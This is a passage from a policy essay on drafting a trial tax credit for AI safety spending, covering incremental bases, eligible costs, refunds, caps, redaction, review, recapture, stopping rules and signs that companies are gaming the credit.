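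Well-managed organizations that are already improving are more likely to apply for the award. If 99% of the benefits would have happened anyway, the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1, which would still be excellent. But a survey of applicants can't establish whether that share was 50%, 99% or 100%. Winning also didn't guarantee good management. The Wallace Company, a Texas distributor of pipes and valves, won in 1990 and was bankrupt within two years.

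The second program has a more obvious selection problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, lets sites with good safety programs fly a special flag. Arbel notes that their injury rates are about 50% below the average for their industries. But a site normally needs an injury rate below a recent industry average to enter the program's top tier. If injury rates in an industry were spread evenly between zero and twice the average, the sites below the average would have rates averaging half of it, even if the flag had no effect.

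Real injury rates are not spread so evenly, and the program may well help. To test this, researchers would have to follow sites before and after they joined and compare them with similar sites that stayed out. In 2009 GAO found that OSHA had not adequately assessed the program's effect, and that some sites had stayed in it after fatal accidents. A site that wants to keep its flag also has a reason to record fewer injuries.

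An AI safety medal would attract the developers with the strongest safety teams first, and their good records could easily make the medal look effective. Officials could get better evidence by recording every leading developer's practices before announcing the medal, then checking which practices changed.

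## Writing the rules of a trial scheme

Americans for Responsible Innovation drafted a 25% credit. A legislator could make it a three-year trial, which would limit the loss if companies gamed it. The redraft below is one way to do this, and legislators could reasonably change most of its terms.

| Term | Published proposal | Trial version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| Spending that earns the credit | All of it, once it passes last year's (in Haykel's example) | Only the part above the base amount |
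| Base amount | Last year's spending | Safety's share of research spending before the trial, applied to this year's research |
| Eligible work | Eight broad areas | A short list, with a way to add to it |
| Companies that owe no tax | Undecided | A refund, after review |
| Caps | None | One per company and one overall |
| Publication | Findings, with redactions | Also failed tests, with a reason for each redaction |
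| Review | Tax officials, who may consult NIST | Technical approval before any payment |
| Recapture | None | For false statements and broken conditions |
| Practices that become mandatory | No rule | The credit ends |

### Paying only for the increase

As Haykel presents the credit, a company that spent $39.9 million last year and $40 million this year would receive $10 million for spending $0.1 million more. A credit on the increase alone would pay it $25,000, so it would have little reason to relabel $0.1 million of another department's spending as safety spending.

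A subsidy can cover only the increase in spending without weakening the incentive. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) describes a company that would have spent $1,000 on research and spends another $100 because of a 20% credit. A credit on the full $1,100 costs the government $220, while a credit on only the extra $100 costs $20. Either way, the company gets 20 cents for each extra dollar it spends, which is the only part of the credit that affects its decision.

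The difficulty is that this year's increase raises next year's base. Suppose a company spent $40 million the year before the trial:

| Spending in the three years | Extra work | Credit if the base is last year's spending | Credit if the base stays at $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m, $50m, $50m | $30m | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| $50m, $40m, $50m | $20m | $5m | $5m |

If the base is last year's spending, the company whose spending swings up and down earns twice as much as the steady one for less work. A company that is growing anyway gains almost nothing by spending more. An extra $1 million this year earns it $250,000 now but costs it $250,000 next year by raising the base. The company gains only a year's use of the money, worth about $23,000 at 10% interest.

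The US research credit began in 1981 with similar terms, paying 25% on spending above the average of the previous three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), Congress changed the formula in 1989 after critics pointed out this problem. The new formula tied the base to each company's ratio of research to sales in 1984–88, which fixed the problem, but the bases gradually became outdated. GAO found that by 2005, 71% of claimants had bases so outdated that a backstop rule gave them the credit on half their spending. More than half of the credit these claimants earned was a windfall.

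AI companies grow so fast that, even in a three-year trial, a fixed base may be far too low by the time it is two years old. The base could instead grow with the company's research budget. If safety made up 5% of a lab's $800 million research budget before the trial, its base would be $40 million. If the budget grew to $960 million, the base would rise to $48 million, and the lab would earn a credit only by spending more than that on safety. The base should never fall below the original $40 million, or a lab could earn a credit by cutting its other research.

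The base year has to end before the government announces the trial, because a company that knows a credit is coming has a reason to classify as little work as possible as safety work that year. Anthropic and probably others keep no separate safety accounts, so reviewers would have to reconstruct the base-year figure from project lists, payroll and computing logs, using the same definitions as for later claims.

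Related companies must also count as one company. Otherwise a lab could move its safety team into a new subsidiary with no spending history and collect $10 million on the same $40 million of work. Congress included a rule against this in the 1981 credit. For a startup with no spending history, the base could be half of its current spending, the minimum GAO recommended considering for the ordinary credit.

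### What an additional dollar costs

Suppose a lab's reported safety spending rises from $40 million to $60 million under a 25% credit. Of the $20 million increase, $6 million is relabelled product work, $8 million would have happened anyway and $6 million is additional work. If all safety spending earns the credit, the government pays $15 million, or $2.50 for each dollar of additional work. If only the increase earns it, the government pays $5 million, or about $0.83 for each dollar of additional work.

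Nobody will know the real split, so it helps to try others:

| Additional share of the $20 million increase | Cost per additional dollar, all spending | Cost per additional dollar, increase only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| 30% | $2.50 | $0.83 |
| 50% | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 75% | $1.00 | $0.33 |

In any other case, the government's cost per additional dollar of work is 0.25 times the spending that earns the credit, divided by the additional work. If that cost is $1, the government could have bought the research directly for the same amount, assuming somebody outside the lab could do it. A credit on the increase costs less than $1 per additional dollar if more than a quarter of the increase is additional, while a credit on all spending requires more than three quarters in this example.

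Catching all the relabelling would cut the cost from $0.83 to $0.58. Raising the base to $48 million instead, as the formula above would if the lab's research had grown by 20%, would cut it to $0.50. Doing both would cut it to $0.25. A better base can therefore save more than perfect inspection, and it is much easier to achieve.

These figures assume that the lab does the same $6 million of additional work under either rule. That is reasonable if the base is fixed or linked to research spending, but not if it is last year's spending. The evidence on incremental credits is mixed. Blandinières and Steinbrenner (2021), in *How Does the Evolution of R&D Tax Incentives Schemes Impact Their Effectiveness?*, combined many earlier evaluations and found larger effects for credits on increases than for credits on total spending. But the early schemes were mostly incremental, so some of the difference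 may be due to when the schemes operated. The Congressional Research Service thinks the current American credit targets extra research no better than a flat credit of about 8.2% would. Tassey (2007), in *Time to restructure the R&E tax credit*, blamed the American credit's weak results on its incremental format and small size. Because the American credit uses a poor base, these criticisms count more against careless drafting than against paying for increases.

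The rules also have to define how the 25% rate interacts with existing tax law. Under current American law, a company that claims the research credit loses an equal amount of its research deduction. At a 21% tax rate, the same treatment would reduce a 25% credit to 19.75%. If the same work could also earn the ordinary research credit, the total subsidy would rise. A trial would be easier to interpret if each dollar of spending could earn only one of the two credits.

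### Eligible work

Broad categories cover useful work that nobody foresaw, but they also admit product work. A short list is easier to check, but officials may leave out something valuable or keep something obsolete. For a trial, the short list seems better, starting with items that outsiders can confirm:

- fees to outside evaluators, whatever they find
- computing and staff time for giving those evaluators access
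- dedicated security equipment that inspectors find in use
- attempts by hired attackers to steal dummy model weights
- preparing interpretability tools and data for public release

This excludes the salaries of most alignment and interpretability researchers, which were much of what the original credit was for. Grants chosen by experts can support their work in the meantime.

A company should be able to propose additions to the list of eligible practices if it can prove they help, as utilities can under FERC's rule. The panel should publish each decision so that competitors can claim for the same kind of work. Otherwise the companies with the best lawyers will end up with private lists.

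Copying the definition of research from the ordinary credit would exclude a lot of safety work. The American rules exclude ordinary quality-control testing, which could include a routine evaluation of a new model. They generally exclude software for a company's own use, such as a monitor for its internal AI agents. They also exclude research after commercial production begins, although many failures appear only once customers are using a model.

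The scheme needs a separate rule for computing because the ordinary credit covers rented computer time but not equipment that a company owns. A lab that rents its chips could claim for the computing used in a safety test, while a lab with its own data center could not. A standard hourly rate for each type of chip would treat both labs alike and stop a company from charging its own safety team an inflated price.

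Even large companies with good tax departments struggle with unclear definitions. GAO found that for each year from 2000 to 2003, examiners recommended cutting the research credits of a group of large corporations by between 16.5% and 27.1%. Some of these companies were stretching the rules, but others couldn't tell in advance what would qualify. Companies give a credit less weight when setting their research budgets if they may lose it in an audit.

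### Companies that owe no tax

The scheme could let a developer running at a loss save the credit for later years, set it against payroll taxes, or take it in cash. OECD's *Tax incentives for research and development* compares how countries treat such firms. Refunds, as in Austria and Norway, give profitable and loss-making firms the same subsidy. Saving the credit for later, as in Spain and Portugal, gives loss-making firms less, and in Brazil and Japan they lose the benefit entirely.

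The delay matters most to young companies. GAO calculated that $1 million of credit used three years late is worth about $864,000 at 5% interest. A startup that pays 15% for its capital and waits five years gets about half the value. Companies couldn't immediately use 44% of the net research credits they earned in 2005, so such delays are common.

The US already lets small startups set research credits against payroll tax, up to $500,000 a year. But a company qualifies only if its annual receipts are $5 million or less, a limit many AI developers outgrow while still losing large sums. A refund is simpler, provided the government pays it only after reviewers have checked the work. Paying the same sum as a grant would have the further advantage of bringing false statements under the False Claims Act.

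### Caps and minimum claims

A cap limits the scheme's cost but can remove the incentive to spend more. In GAO's example, if the company that would have spent $1,000 anyway gets a flat 20% credit limited to $80, it collects the $80 and has no reason to increase its spending. The same can happen with a credit that covers only increases in spending. Anthropic's safety computing costs very roughly $1 billion a year, so a $10 million cap on a broad credit would stop rewarding the company once that spending rose by 4%, and most of that rise would probably happen anyway.

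With the short list above, $10 million per company would go much further, supporting a $40 million increase in outside testing and dedicated security. Caps may do little harm if governments set them sensibly. Blandinières and Steinbrenner found no sign that caps or advance approval made research incentives less effective.

The government also needs to decide what happens if claims exceed the total budget. It could scale every claim down, but then no company would know its rate when planning its work. Paying claims in the order they arrive would favor companies with lawyers ready to file. The Treasury and the IRS took a third approach with the 48C credit for clean-energy manufacturing and similar projects, which had $10 billion to distribute. The IRS's *Initial Guidance Establishing Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit Allocation* (2023) describes allocating the credit in rounds, after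 the Energy Department had reviewed the proposals. Allocating in rounds is slower, but it lets reviewers choose among the proposals.

A minimum claim size would spare officials many small, doubtful claims. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) reports that when Britain consulted on a minimum for its research relief, supporters mostly suggested £10,000 to £25,000, but others warned that companies would inflate their costs to reach it. The credit could avoid that incentive by ignoring the first $100,000 of every company's increase, so that a company whose increase was $1 above that would gain only 25 cents.

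### Publication and redaction

Some findings, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, would help attackers if published. The government could require full publication, let companies redact, or let them report to officials in confidence. Redaction is the sensible compromise, but if companies decide what to remove without explaining why, the public may learn very little from the work it helped pay for.

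The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, would require companies to justify their redactions. A credit could borrow this and add three conditions:

- Reviewers see the unredacted version.
- A company may redact to protect security, but not to hide a poor result.
- Anything it holds back for commercial reasons becomes public after a year.

The last condition will annoy companies because a year, though a long time in AI, may not be long enough to protect a valuable method. They could keep such work secret by not claiming the subsidy for it.

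### Technical review before payment

Officials can review a project before it starts, after the work but before the claim, or after paying. Canada introduced optional reviews before projects start in April 2026. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Innovate with confidence* (2026) promises companies with a gross income under $25 million a decision within eight weeks, valid for up to three years. Companies new to the tax credit must also meet a specialist. If officials later review the spending on an approved project, they aim to finish in 90 days instead of 180.

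Britain reviews claims later in the process. Its advance guidance pilot runs until May 2027 and aims to answer within 40 days, but HMRC's *Check if you can apply for advance assurance* limits each company to two applications, each covering one project and one issue. Britain's older service attracted few users, partly because it was slow and open only to small first-time claimants. Some eligible claimants also thought that using it would invite HMRC to reject their claims.

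The 48C credit has the most thorough review. An applicant sends the Energy Department a concept paper, then an application of about 35 pages, and the IRS sends successful applicants an allocation letter. The company has two years to show that it has met requirements such as permits, and another two to bring the project into service, according to Energy Communities IWG (2024). It receives the credit only after the project is in service. The Department of Energy's *48C Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit FAQs* (2024) also rules out property in service before the award, which stops companies from claiming for old equipment but not for equipment they were about to buy anyway.

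That timetable might suit a secure data center but would be too slow for evaluating a model that the developer will replace in six months. The trial could use Canada's eight-week timetable for new kinds of work and let companies start listed work immediately at their own risk. In both cases, the government would pay only after checking that the work took place.

Finding reviewers is harder. Companies told HMRC that its staff often lacked the expertise to assess technical claims. HMRC now has a panel of six outside experts in fields including AI, but they advise on guidance, not individual claims. A safety credit would need experts to assess each claim, probably through NIST, and they would have to disclose any payments from AI companies.

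### Recapture

Until there is a safety standard, the government can fairly take money back only for facts it can prove, such as a false statement, a missing test result, or equipment the company never used. The IRS's *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit* (2013) gives an example from an earlier version of the 48C credit. A company's certification lapsed if it did not bring its project into service within three years, and the tax code's ordinary recapture rules applied to the credit. Under those rules, the share a company must repay for disposing of equipment early falls by 20 percentage points for each full year of use. That would suit a secure server, which may be obsolete before the five-year recapture period ends.

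Repayment alone does little to deter false claims. If inspectors catch one false claim in five, a company that wrongly claims $10 million expects to repay $2 million. Cheating stops being profitable on average only if the company must repay at least five times the claim. The multiple should apply only when an executive knew a statement was false or made it recklessly, because honest mistakes deserve gentler treatment.

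The government could also hold back a fifth of each payment for a year. This costs an honest company little, and officials can keep the money if the company fails or disputes the repayment.

### When a practice becomes mandatory

The credit should end for any practice that the law requires, as FERC's incentive for utilities does. This could matter soon because of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925. The bill would require developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. Both duties would start a year after the bill became law. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

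State requirements should count too, or a lab would earn a federal credit for obeying California law. The rule should apply to each company separately, so that a startup below the federal threshold could still earn a credit for hiring an auditor after its larger rivals had lost the credit.

Legislators also have to choose whether the credit ends when a law requiring the practice passes or at the deadline for complying with it. Ending it at the deadline would reward delay, as state regulators warned about FERC's incentive. Ending it when the law passes looks better for a trial because it avoids this, although some work might start later as a result.

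Voluntary promises, such as the one to use outside auditors in September's White House pact, are trickier. If the government refused to pay for anything a company had promised, companies would stop making promises. One compromise is to refuse payment only for practices that companies promised before the government announced the trial.

The trial also needs a firm end date. By 2009 Congress had extended the temporary research credit 13 times, often retroactively, which paid companies for work they had already done. It made the credit permanent in 2015. The safety credit should expire unless Congress votes to renew it after seeing a published evaluation. The government would still pay for projects that reviewers had approved before it expired.

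### Learning from a handful of developers

Six companies signed the September pact, and a trial might include about that many large developers. Suppose officials chose three of six by lottery to receive the credit first. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the credit had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three paid companies would increase their safety work more than all three unpaid ones. Any less clear result would be very weak evidence that the credit worked.

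For the large developers, it makes more sense to collect detailed records. Each would report its safety staff, computing, outside testing and security controls for the two years before the trial and throughout it. It would also hand over the budget its board approved before the trial was announced, which is the best available evidence of what it would have done without the subsidy. Evaluators should follow individual teams as well as totals. If a lab moves 30 engineers to safety work, its reported safety spending rises and its reported spending on other research falls, but the same happens if it only changes their job titles. Evaluators could tell which had happened by checking what a sample of those engineers did before and after the change.

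Smaller firms allow a proper experiment. A lottery could divide them into three groups that enter the scheme a year apart, so that later groups serve as a comparison for earlier ones. Every firm gets the credit eventually, so there should be fewer complaints. Some firms may postpone work until they enter, which would exaggerate the credit's apparent effect. Evaluators should therefore also compare the waiting firms' spending with their earlier plans.

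The experiment may still be too small. Suppose 20 of 60 firms enter first and the true effect is a 15% increase in safety spending, the estimate from Tsoy's model for a 25% discount. If spending growth typically varies by 40 percentage points from firm to firm, the trial would have about a 28% chance of detecting the effect. With 300 firms, 100 of them entering first, the chance would be about 86%, but there may not be 300 suitable firms. Small companies also tend to respond more to credits than large ones do, so a good result wouldn't establish how the big labs would respond.

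Besides measuring spending, the trial should have experts judge what the money produced. They could score papers, tools and test reports from before and during the trial without seeing the names, the dates or whether the credit had paid for them. Experts may recognize a rival's work anyway, and they often disagree, so each item needs several scorers. Evaluators should mix in some ordinary product research rewritten to sound like safety work. If the experts score it as highly as genuine safety work, neither they nor the scheme's reviewers can be trusted to spot relabelling.

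### Stopping rules

Officials who run a program rarely want to close it, and companies that earn money from it will always find some success to point to. The law should therefore say beforehand what would end the trial, and a body that doesn't run it should apply the rules. The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but they could look like this:

- **Cost:** After two years, evaluators estimate a range for the cost per additional dollar. If even the lowest figure is above $1, the credit ends. If the highest is below $1, Congress considers expanding it. Otherwise the trial runs its third year unchanged.
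- **Bad claims:** If reviewers reject more than 15% of the money claimed for an item, they suspend that item until they have rewritten its definition.
- **Quality:** If blind scorers rate the subsidized work no better than the disguised product research, the credit ends.
- **Take-up:** If fewer than two large developers and ten smaller firms apply in the first year, officials may change the terms once. If that doesn't help, the credit ends.
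- **Security:** If thieves get model weights or test questions through a reviewer, all outside access stops until investigators know how it happened.

The cost rule is the most important and the hardest to apply. With a 25% credit on the increase, the rule is met if at least a quarter of the increase was additional, and informed people may disagree about that even after reading the same budgets. Reviewers also need to check every large claim within the year, because British-style audit results that arrive three years later would be useless for a three-year trial.

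### Signs of gaming and of non-use

None of the following proves that a company is cheating, since each has an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending jumps, but safety staff, computing and outside testing hardly change | Higher salaries or prices | Payroll for named teams |
| Spending rises and falls in alternate years | Testing follows model releases | Dates of the work, not just the invoices |
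| Many cost codes change just before the first claim | The company is tidying its accounts for the credit | What those employees did before |
| A new subsidiary makes a large claim | A real reorganization | Spending by the whole group |
| Outside testers raise their prices sharply | A shortage of testers | What they charge customers who can't claim |
| Published evaluations contain almost no failures | The models improved | The full log of tests |
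| Companies amend old claims upward | They found a genuine error | Whether anybody knew of the work at the time |

Companies commonly amend past tax returns to claim more of the ordinary research credit. GAO found that amended returns raised large corporations' claims by up to 5.4% a year for 2000 to 2003. A credit that a company discovers years later cannot have influenced its research, so the trial could refuse amendments that increase a claim.

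An unused credit is easier to miss because it causes no scandal. Few applications are the obvious sign, but officials should also look at who applies. If the only claimants already had outside testers and secure servers, the credit is probably paying for existing practices. If companies ask for guidance and then never apply, the paperwork may cost more than the credit is worth, as it seems to have done for many electric utilities. Long waits for a decision are also a bad sign, as are large amounts of credit that companies have earned but can't use.

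Calling a few research directors would also be worthwhile, since Arbel expects the credit to work by changing their decisions. If a company's tax department claims the credit every year but its research director has never heard of it, the credit probably hasn't changed any of the director's decisions.
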